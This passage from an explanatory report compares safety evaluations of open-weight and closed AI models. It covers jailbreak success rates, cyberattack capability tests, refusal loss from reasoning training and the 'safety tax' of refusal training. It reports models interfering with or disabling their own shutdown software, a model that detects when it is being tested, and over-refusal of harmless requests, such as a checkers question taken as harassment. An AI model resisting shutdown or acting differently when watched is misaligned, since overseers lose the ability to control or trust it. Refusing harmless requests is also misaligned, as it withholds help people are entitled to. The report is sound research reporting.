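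*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) found a similar mixture. It scores developers on the severe risks that the European Union's code of practice for AI covers, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and mass manipulation, with higher scores being better. Anthropic came first with 73.5 and OpenAI second with 67.5. Z.ai scored 59.3, almost the same as xAI's 59.6 and well above Google's 50.9. Alibaba scored 48.3, Meta 33.9 and DeepSeek 31.6. The French company Mistral came last with 17.9.

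Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, but their scores differ by nearly 28 points, about twice the difference between Z.ai and Anthropic. Individual scores should be read with caution because they combine refusals of harmful requests with answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power and siding with other AI systems. Still, the spread is wide enough to make "Chinese open-weight model" a poor guide to how a model behaves. Deployers need results for the specific model they plan to run, and preferably for the specific version.

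### When someone attacks the safeguards

Models that seem similar under ordinary questioning can respond differently under attack, as in the study Ubicloud commissioned. FAR.AI found the largest difference between direct requests and attacks in a recent model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack.

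Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has publicly defended restricting access to its own strongest hacking models. They also know Claude's defences far better than outsiders do, and Anthropic may already have trained Claude to resist attacks like these. The comparison with Claude is therefore weaker evidence than the result for GLM-5.3 alone, which others can check because the weights are public.

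GLM-5.3 gave way often, although CAISI had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, moderately resistant to jailbreaks. The more obvious explanation is that the tests used different attacks, though Z.ai could also have weakened the safeguards between versions. CAISI took its jailbreaks from a public list, and Z.ai may well have trained GLM-5.2 against some of them. Resistance to known attacks is useful because many people who misuse a model will try those first, but it doesn't show how well the model would resist someone who looks for a new one.

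Closed models have this problem too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of each of four leading models. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

### Kimi K3's safeguards and its skill

A model that never refuses is dangerous only to the extent that it can help with harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested both Kimi K3's cyber capabilities and its safeguards, and published their joint results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

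However, Kimi K3 was much worse at this work than the best American models. The exact exploit-development scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | Exploit-development score | Average step reached in a 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |

The exploit-development score comes from 41 flaws in V8 and gives credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and K3 for none. Scores can shift a little between runs. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, a three-point difference, which is small compared with the 44-point gap.

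In the 32-step test, the model has to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One closed model had completed it in six out of ten attempts, and another in seven out of ten.

The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had made sure that a way through existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is far from showing that it could break into a well-run bank.

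The testers switched off the American companies' filters for this comparison to measure what the models could do. The American models came out as much more dangerous in principle, which is almost the reverse of what a safeguard test would show. Customers of the public services can't use the models without the filters.

### Why risk depends on both

The two measurements fit together in a simple calculation:

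chance that one attempt succeeds = chance that the safeguards let it through × chance that the model can do the job

Suppose K3 completes the 32-step attack one time in ten and its safeguards let every attempt through. Its overall success rate is then 10%. A closed model that can complete the attack seven times in ten would be safer in this test only if its safeguards stopped more than about 86% of attempts. If they stopped 99%, its success rate would be 0.7%.

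These figures come from only ten attempts per model, so they are more useful for illustrating the reasoning than for measuring the risk. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each of K3's attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one works. Someone running the weights on their own machines can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing, whereas on a closed service every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice and close the account. The success rate per attempt therefore understates the difference between open-weight models and closed services.

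By the same calculation, a closed model that succeeds seven times in ten would be far more dangerous than K3 if someone found a reliable way past its safeguards, at least until the company fixed the problem.

The Next Web reports that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that always helps can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that nearly always refuses.

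Testers can also try to measure willingness and ability together by comparing a response with what someone could have found without AI. Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches and graded how much each response added. In its pilot, about a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models did so at least once, and nine of those gave accurate content that someone could act on. CAISI's biology test didn't grade accuracy, so it would have treated a confident wrong answer the same as a correct one.

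An open model's weak hacking ability protects people only until a more capable model is released. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. In July 2026, the security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, published by Qazinform, reports that by October its successor, GLM-5.3, had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused no offensive task. The leading closed models were still well ahead, with nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate assessments. GLM-5.2 had already accepted every hacking task that SaferAI gave it, so GLM-5.3 was more dangerous because it was more capable, not because it was more willing to help.

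GLM-5.3 is closer still on individual software flaws. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by about four months. The size of its lag therefore depends on the task. It exploits single flaws much more easily than it completes attacks that require many steps in the right order.

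A developer can lower either side of the calculation. Moonshot lowered the capability side by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but this does not limit the model's knowledge of chemistry or biology.

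## Why cheap or open models may refuse less

People often explain the gap by money. A developer with a small training budget has to save somewhere, and safety is a tempting place to do it because customers rarely notice safety work until something goes wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. The developer spent much less on training than its competitors.
2. Part of the saving came from doing less safety work.
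3. The model refuses fewer harmful requests as a result.

DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example. There is good evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 cheaply and that R1 is easy to jailbreak. It is much harder to find evidence that DeepSeek saved money on safety, or that doing so made R1 easier to jailbreak.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek-R1

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, made an early version of the argument in a blog post with University of Pennsylvania researchers on 31 January 2025. They ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1 on 50 requests picked at random from the 400 in HarmBench. A request counted as a failure if any jailbreak worked, and the program found one for all 50. Fortune (2025) and other outlets soon reported the 100% failure rate.

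Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). Cisco's claim is about the methods, but Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* presents the small budget as the cause. A rich company can use the same methods. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and its o1-preview had the lowest failure rate in Cisco's test, at 26%. Distillation can't explain R1's result, because according to Cisco, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1.

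The evidence on cost is better. Cisco cited a reported training cost of about $6 million, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) gives DeepSeek's later figure of about $294,000. The figures probably cover different stages of training. Both are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that Cisco says a leading model requires.

Cisco gave no figures for what DeepSeek spent on safety. *DeepSeek-R1* later reported 66,000 pairs of answers for training helpfulness and 106,000 labelled examples for safety, which shows that DeepSeek did not skip safety work. The number of examples doesn't measure their quality, and testing the argument properly would require comparable figures from OpenAI or Anthropic.

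The other models' results are a bigger problem for the argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36% of the requests, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. That is 48 requests out of 50, only two fewer than R1. The 95% confidence intervals, by Wilson's method, are 93% to 100% for R1 and 87% to 99% for Llama, so the test can't establish that R1 was weaker. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, and Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. Commenters on Cisco's post also pointed out that OpenAI's closed GPT-4o had done little better, and one put ChatGPT's failure rate at 86%.

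Cisco's test shows that R1 was easy to jailbreak, as were some models from much richer companies. Cisco's post about the test recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails, which the company sells.

### Cheap, open models that resist attacks

Low cost and open weights do not seem to be enough to make a model unsafe. At least one cheap open model did well in November 2025, when Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, compared several Chinese open-weight models with Claude and GPT. Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming* describes about 300 prompts per model, some harmful, some borderline and some neutral.

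| Model | Weights | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Closed | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Open | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | Open | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | Open | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Open | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 87% | 32% |

MiniMax M2 is a cheap, open reasoning model that resisted every jailbreak. MiniMax says it costs 8% as much as Claude Sonnet and runs twice as fast. M2's three-point lead over GPT-4.5 amounts to nine prompts at most, so it is safer to call the two about equal. Its 58-point lead over Kimi K2 is much harder to dismiss. MiniMax also ranked close behind the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which used different requests.

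Holistic AI sells testing, filters and monitoring to companies that use open models, so it benefits both from good results for MiniMax, which make such models look usable, and from bad results for Kimi and QwQ, which make its products look necessary. After talking with Holistic AI's team, Kerravala (2025) recommends in *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* that companies consider its platform. Holistic AI doesn't say whether it ran the weights itself or used the developers' services. If it used MiniMax's service, a filter there may have improved MiniMax's results.

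Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 72B is another counterexample. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 83.0% on HarmBench, about the same as the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3%) and well ahead of GPT-4o (72.7%).

Open models also differ greatly from one another. In a later Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them with single messages and with longer conversations in which an automated attacker kept adjusting its approach. The average attack success rate was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. In conversations, it ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 93% for Mistral Large 2. Because all eight models are open, openness can't explain this 67-point range. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that closed models have the same weakness to some degree.

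"Cheap" can also mean small and inexpensive to run. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in *THINKSAFE*, using StrongREJECT, a set of prohibited requests. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 66% of them, the 1.7-billion version to 36% and the 4-billion version to 8%. But the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 was safer than the largest on the new prompts that Deniz and colleagues wrote. Small models may therefore be less safe in some families, but not in all.

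### How reasoning training can weaken refusals

Another explanation is that reasoning training weakens refusal behaviour the model learned earlier. Reasoning and refusal depend on the same weights. If a developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and then rewards it only for correct answers to mathematics problems, the changes that improve its mathematics can also make it refuse less.

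Writing out a trace also changes when a model decides whether to refuse. Ordinary models usually refuse at once, but *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 tends to decide in its trace. R1 refuses if it concludes there that the request is unsafe, and carries out the task if the trace never addresses safety.

Zhou and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning relatives. They paired R1-70B with Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output to make R1-70B, and R1 with DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model. The tests included 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, and 500 requests to run harmful code. The table gives the share of safe responses.

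| Model | Reasoning | Broad policy test | Cyberattack help | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% |
| R1-70B | Yes | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Yes | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% |

R1-70B began as Llama and was less safe than Llama on every test, which is good evidence for the explanation. R1 did worse than V3 on both hacking tests but about 13 points better on the broad test. R1 had safety training after most of its reasoning training, which may have restored refusals to the kinds of request it covered. R1-70B probably had no such safety training.

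o3-mini is a reasoning model too, and it was by far the safest. OpenAI's filters may have helped it, but the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning inevitably makes a model unsafe. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 simply had too little safety training.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the visible reasoning trace accounts for much of the drop in safety from V3 to R1. Without a filter, V3 scored 67% on HarmBench. R1 scored 9 points lower when only its final answers were visible and 32 points lower when the trace was visible too.

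### Switching the reasoning off

One experiment gives more direct evidence that written reasoning is involved. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, once with written reasoning and once without. The models were much less safe with reasoning on, and turning it off made them safe again.

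The weights were the same in both conditions, so reasoning training can't have erased the models' ability to refuse. Something about writing the trace must keep them from using that ability.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. On StrongREJECT, the share of harmful requests that the three models failed to refuse fell from 51–66% to 5–7%. This is consistent with the idea that the timing of the decision matters, but doesn't prove it, because the training also gave the models practice on about 5,000 harmful requests, which may explain some of the improvement.

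Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in models that read images as well as text. On one benchmark, 69% of attacks succeeded against one of these models, R1-Onevision, compared with 19% against the model it came from. They first tried generating up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step and keeping the safest, but even the best fell short of their safety threshold. They then used a separate safety model to check the reasoning and insert the words "Wait, think safely" when a step looked dangerous. The attack success rate fell to 6%, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. A three-word reminder could hardly teach a model to refuse, so the model was probably still able to respond safely but very unlikely to do so under attack.

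Lee and colleagues propose that models that comply with harmful requests can still recognise the harm. They told Qwen3 and small R1 models that a request was harmful and that they should refuse it, then trained each model on its own refusals and the reasoning behind them. Afterwards the models refused more often even without the instruction. Qwen3 1.7B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 36% to 10%. But the instruction had already identified the requests as harmful, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the models could explain a refusal than that they had recognised the harm by themselves.

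Most of these experiments used small models, and many of those models learned to reason by copying a larger model's output. The effect could be weaker in a model like Kimi K3, whose developer may have trained it on safety and reasoning together. If reasoning does make K3 refuse less, Agarwal's comparison of two services understates how much Moonshot's filter increased refusals, because only Moonshot's service had reasoning on and it still refused more often.

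Reasoning training also doesn't fully explain Holistic AI's results. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, resisted far fewer jailbreaks than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct, which fits this explanation. But MiniMax M2, also a reasoning model, resisted every jailbreak, while Kimi K2 Instruct, which Moonshot released before its reasoning version of K2, resisted only 42%.

### The missing filter

Some of the gap may come from testing rather than training, because people often test closed models with their filters on and open models without any. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's filter raised its HarmBench score, with the trace included, from 35.0% to 89.3%. That moved R1 from last of the seven systems in DeepSeek's table to ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which DeepSeek tested with whatever filters their providers used.

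DeepSeek had an interest in showing that its filter works, and it counted every blocked request as safe, so a filter could score higher by blocking too much. The comparison still shows that the same weights can rank last or near the top in safety, depending on the safeguards around them.

The most recent independent evidence is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without added guardrails. In one set of tests, the model interfered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

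This large difference is weak evidence that open models refuse less because they have no filter. Interfering with a shutdown differs from answering a harmful request and may have a different cause. Concordia AI also found that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown scenarios, so its behaviour in normal use could be better or worse.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, found that instructions alone can have a similar effect. In October, it tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, through DeepSeek's public API, without funding from the company. After a warning that shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A deployer could include that command in any model's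 standing instructions.

Concordia AI's jailbreak tests bear more directly on refusals. Adaptive attacks lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. They therefore offset a good part of the drop, but can't have offset all of it in every subject.

People can jailbreak R1 on DeepSeek's own website too. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describe doing this to get instructions for making drugs and weapons. They assumed the filter was on. When they tried one of the same prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts.

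CAISI ran both R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 without filters, so filters cannot explain GLM-5.2's much better refusals. They probably reflect its training, although the requests may have differed.

### What developers choose to work on

Chang and colleagues think that developers' priorities explain much of the difference between open models. They quote Meta as putting developers "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral as acknowledging that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. In conversations, attacks succeeded 87% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.3 and 93% on Mistral's model. OpenAI and Google wrote more about safety in their technical reports, and attacks succeeded 40% of the time on OpenAI's open model and 26% on Google's.

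This pattern is loose because it rests on only eight models. Gemma 3 1B is tiny, so it may have done well in conversations because it often failed to produce anything useful to an attacker, even when it didn't refuse. It was no safer than average against single messages, which would be surprising if Google's safety training explained its result in conversations.

Chang and colleagues also read the lack of safety discussion in reports from Alibaba and DeepSeek as a sign that the companies gave safety little weight. But a company can do safety work without publishing it. DeepSeek had privately tested its models for severe risks by September 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, which added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such results. Secrecy may still weaken safeguards indirectly. If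 customers can easily compare coding scores but can't compare safety results, a developer gains more from improving its coding scores.

Many customers don't want stronger refusals. Several readers objected to Cisco's post, including one who considered the lack of blocking a feature and another who suggested that developers who build a model into their own software may prefer fewer built-in restrictions. Hugging Face benefited from fewer refusals after its break-in, when GLM 5.2 analysed the evidence after commercial models had refused. V4.1 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its October release, probably because of its low cost and good performance.

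Safety training can also lower reasoning scores, which gives a developer competing on those scores another reason to do less of it. But MiniMax promotes M2 as a coding model and still made it hard to jailbreak, so developers don't have to choose between capability and safety.

Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. Z.ai may have failed to train GLM-5.2 to refuse exploit-development tasks like CAISI's, or may have decided that security professionals should get help with them. A tester who counts every exploit as a failure will record a safety gap in both cases, but more safety spending would help only in the first.

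A company can put a great deal of work into controlling its model's answers and still do badly on a test that American researchers designed around cyberattacks, because it may have different standards for what to block. DeepSeek's written standards for its filter cover weapons, hacking and fraud, but also profanity, predictions of a stock market crash and false promises to upgrade a customer's service. They also require answers to follow local policies and laws. Capacity Media notes that R1 blocks content at odds with the Chinese government's views.

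Developers of open models also have less reason to worry about what happens after release. A company that hosts its model pays for the staff who deal with abuse, and may lose customers or face regulators if something goes wrong. When someone misuses a downloaded copy, most of the harm falls on the victims and perhaps the deployer, and the developer may never hear about it. DeepSeek acknowledges that open release risks misuse and advises deployers to add their own filter, which is sensible but leaves them to do the work and pay for it.

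The evidence for this argument is so far weaker than the theory. OpenAI and Google give up the same control when they publish weights, yet their open models did comparatively well in Cisco's conversations. The companies may care more because a scandal over an open model would also hurt their closed products. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro even though it had little to gain commercially from doing so.

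DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the clearest sign that developers' choices affect safety. Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April version. Both were open-weight models from the same company, so neither openness nor the company's nationality can explain the improvement. But even the August version tried to persuade people on harmful topics more often than the other models Concordia AI tested, including the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Outside testing has also become more common. Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release in November, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

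## Whether safety training costs capability

Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can make it worse at mathematics, science or coding. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. In experiments so far, crude ways of teaching refusals have ruined a model's reasoning, while better ones have usually lowered its scores by at most a few points out of 100.

Sun and colleagues define the tax using a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems:

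safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

A model whose score falls from 65 to 62 after safety training has a tax of 3 points, and one whose score rises to 67 has a tax of zero. Because the tax can't be negative, random variation between tests can produce one where none exists. If safety training had no real effect and the measured change varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average measured tax would still be about 0.8 points. Signed changes, which include gains, are therefore a better measure.

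Over-refusal is different from a loss of capability. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-trained model that refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it treated the question as possible harassment. The model could still have been good at checkers. Over-refusal can lower measured capability, though, if a model starts refusing mathematics problems. The amount a developer spends on computing for safety training is also a separate matter, since it doesn't determine how much the model's scores fall.

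### The experiment behind the name

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the term to reasoning models in March 2025. It tested s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct on problems with written-out reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained the model further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, making five passes through the set and adjusting all the weights.

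They did this with two kinds of refusal. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. The other examples came from SafeChain, an existing dataset whose traces contain long discussions of why a request is harmful.

The reasoning tests were 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The safety test used 1,000 new harmful questions, and a moderation model judged the answers.

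| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then short fixed refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or refusals with reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much less safe, which fits the idea that it weakens refusals. Training on short refusals then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain's refusals lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen model.

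Results were less consistent for two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, whose capability was tested only on GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered the score of one, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, from 55.6 to 40.4, the same score as the original Qwen model. SafeChain lowered its score by just 1.0 point, but reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the other model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

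### What 1,000 examples can show

The drop in accuracy from training on short refusals is too large to be chance. On MATH500 alone, s1.1-32B went from 458 correct answers to 244. The 7.1-point drop from training on SafeChain is less certain, because nearly half of it comes from AIME, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve.

The training set was also unusual because it contained only refusals of harmful requests. A model that sees the same one-sentence trace 5,000 times may learn not to reason about any request. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports signs of this in the smaller s1.1-7B. After similar training, the model relied heavily on stock refusals, which the researchers think explains why its answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with its earlier ones. If it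 was refusing some of those problems, part of the measured safety tax was over-refusal.

The "harmful" label covers some very mild requests. One example that Huang and colleagues discuss asks for a Spanish swear word. The original reasoning model gave the right word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, so it was less capable on this request and no safer.

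Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1's safety training, might give different results. But reinforcement learning doesn't seem to prevent the loss of capability by itself. Sun and colleagues compared five existing safety methods, four of them based on reinforcement learning, on a 7-billion-parameter model. All five lowered the model's average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge, by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

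The original experiment is good evidence that a final stage of training only on refusals can severely damage a reasoning model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of mixing safety examples with mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation.

### Why a safety update can harm reasoning

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each goal has a loss, a number that falls as the model improves, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the size of the step, one safety step changes the reasoning loss by about:

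change in reasoning loss ≈ −η × (g_s · g_r)

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. The safety step also helps reasoning if the inner product is positive, but raises the reasoning loss if it is negative, and this rise is the tax. This first-order approximation works well for small steps but ignores how the gradients change along the way.

For example, a model with only two weights could have a reasoning-loss gradient g_r = (1, 0) and a safety-loss gradient g_s = (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, so a safety step of size 0.1 raises the reasoning loss by 0.06. The same step lowers the safety loss by 0.1, because the squared length of g_s is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

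SAVeR², the method Sun and colleagues developed, removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ |g_r|²] × g_r

In the example, this gives (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The inner product with g_r is now zero, so the step no longer harms reasoning to first order. But the squared length of the safety gradient has fallen from 1 to 0.64, so a step of the same size now lowers the safety loss by only 0.064. The developer may need more steps to reach the same level of safety.

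The share of the signal lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A slight conflict, with a cosine of −0.1, removes only 1%. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the correction removes the whole safety gradient, and no small step in that direction can improve safety without harming reasoning. Whether safety training inherently reduces reasoning ability therefore depends partly on the angle, which depends on the examples used for each goal.

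The correction doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its test scores, because some second-order harm can remain. Sun and colleagues show that this harm has an upper limit, which depends partly on the sum of the squared step sizes. Taking twice as many steps of half the size would halve that limit, other things being equal.

SAVeR² has a more practical weakness in how it chooses reasoning problems. At each step it draws a set of problems and calculates g_r from only those that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety signal but leaves out the problems that conflict most, where safety training is most likely to harm performance.

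### What SAVeR² achieved

On a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The same model lost 0.2 and 0.4 points on two tests of professional work. General ability rose by 1.5 points in the 1.5-billion version and by 0.5 points in the 14-billion version.

The model's average score fell only slightly, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competitive programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or ten fewer problems solved. Small gains elsewhere, including in mathematics and general knowledge, nearly offset this drop in the average. For a deployer who wants the model for programming, the coding result matters more than the average.

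The gradient correction accounts for only part of the success. Without it, the model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500 and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems throughout, which can hide damage from the safety training. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained only on those problems.

Over-refusal is a bigger problem. The training raised the share of harmless prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 22.3%, averaged over three tests, even though Sun and colleagues had included harmless prompts in the training to prevent this. Without those prompts, the model refused 47.7%. Many of the test prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

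The best safety score, 92.8, and the lower refusal rate on harmless prompts, 22.3%, also seem to come from different versions of the model. The 92.8 appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, because their results match on the safety tests they share. The version that refused 22.3% scored about three points lower on those tests. The general-ability figures also seem to come from the 47.7% version, so the capability loss from safety training in the 22.3% version is unknown.

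Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1, in one of the few experiments on a model that large. The model's score for safe reasoning traces rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU has more than 10,000 questions, so the 1.3-point loss is probably not due to chance, and Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they say the method effectively eliminates the tax. They report no mathematics or coding scores for this model, although R1's reasoning training was meant to improve those skills.

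### Who writes the refusals

Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported nearly the opposite of a safety tax. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of that work, training on SafeChain made models safer and raised some of their reasoning scores. The full dataset has about 40,000 examples and includes harmless requests. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of the harmful ones, which may explain much of the disagreement.

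Lee and colleagues retested both datasets and also tested ThinkSafe, their method of training a model on its own refusals and its own normal answers to harmless prompts. A separate safety model filters out anything unsafe. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the average score on four reasoning tests.

| Model | Score before | Short fixed refusals | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
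| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +3.5 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −0.1 |

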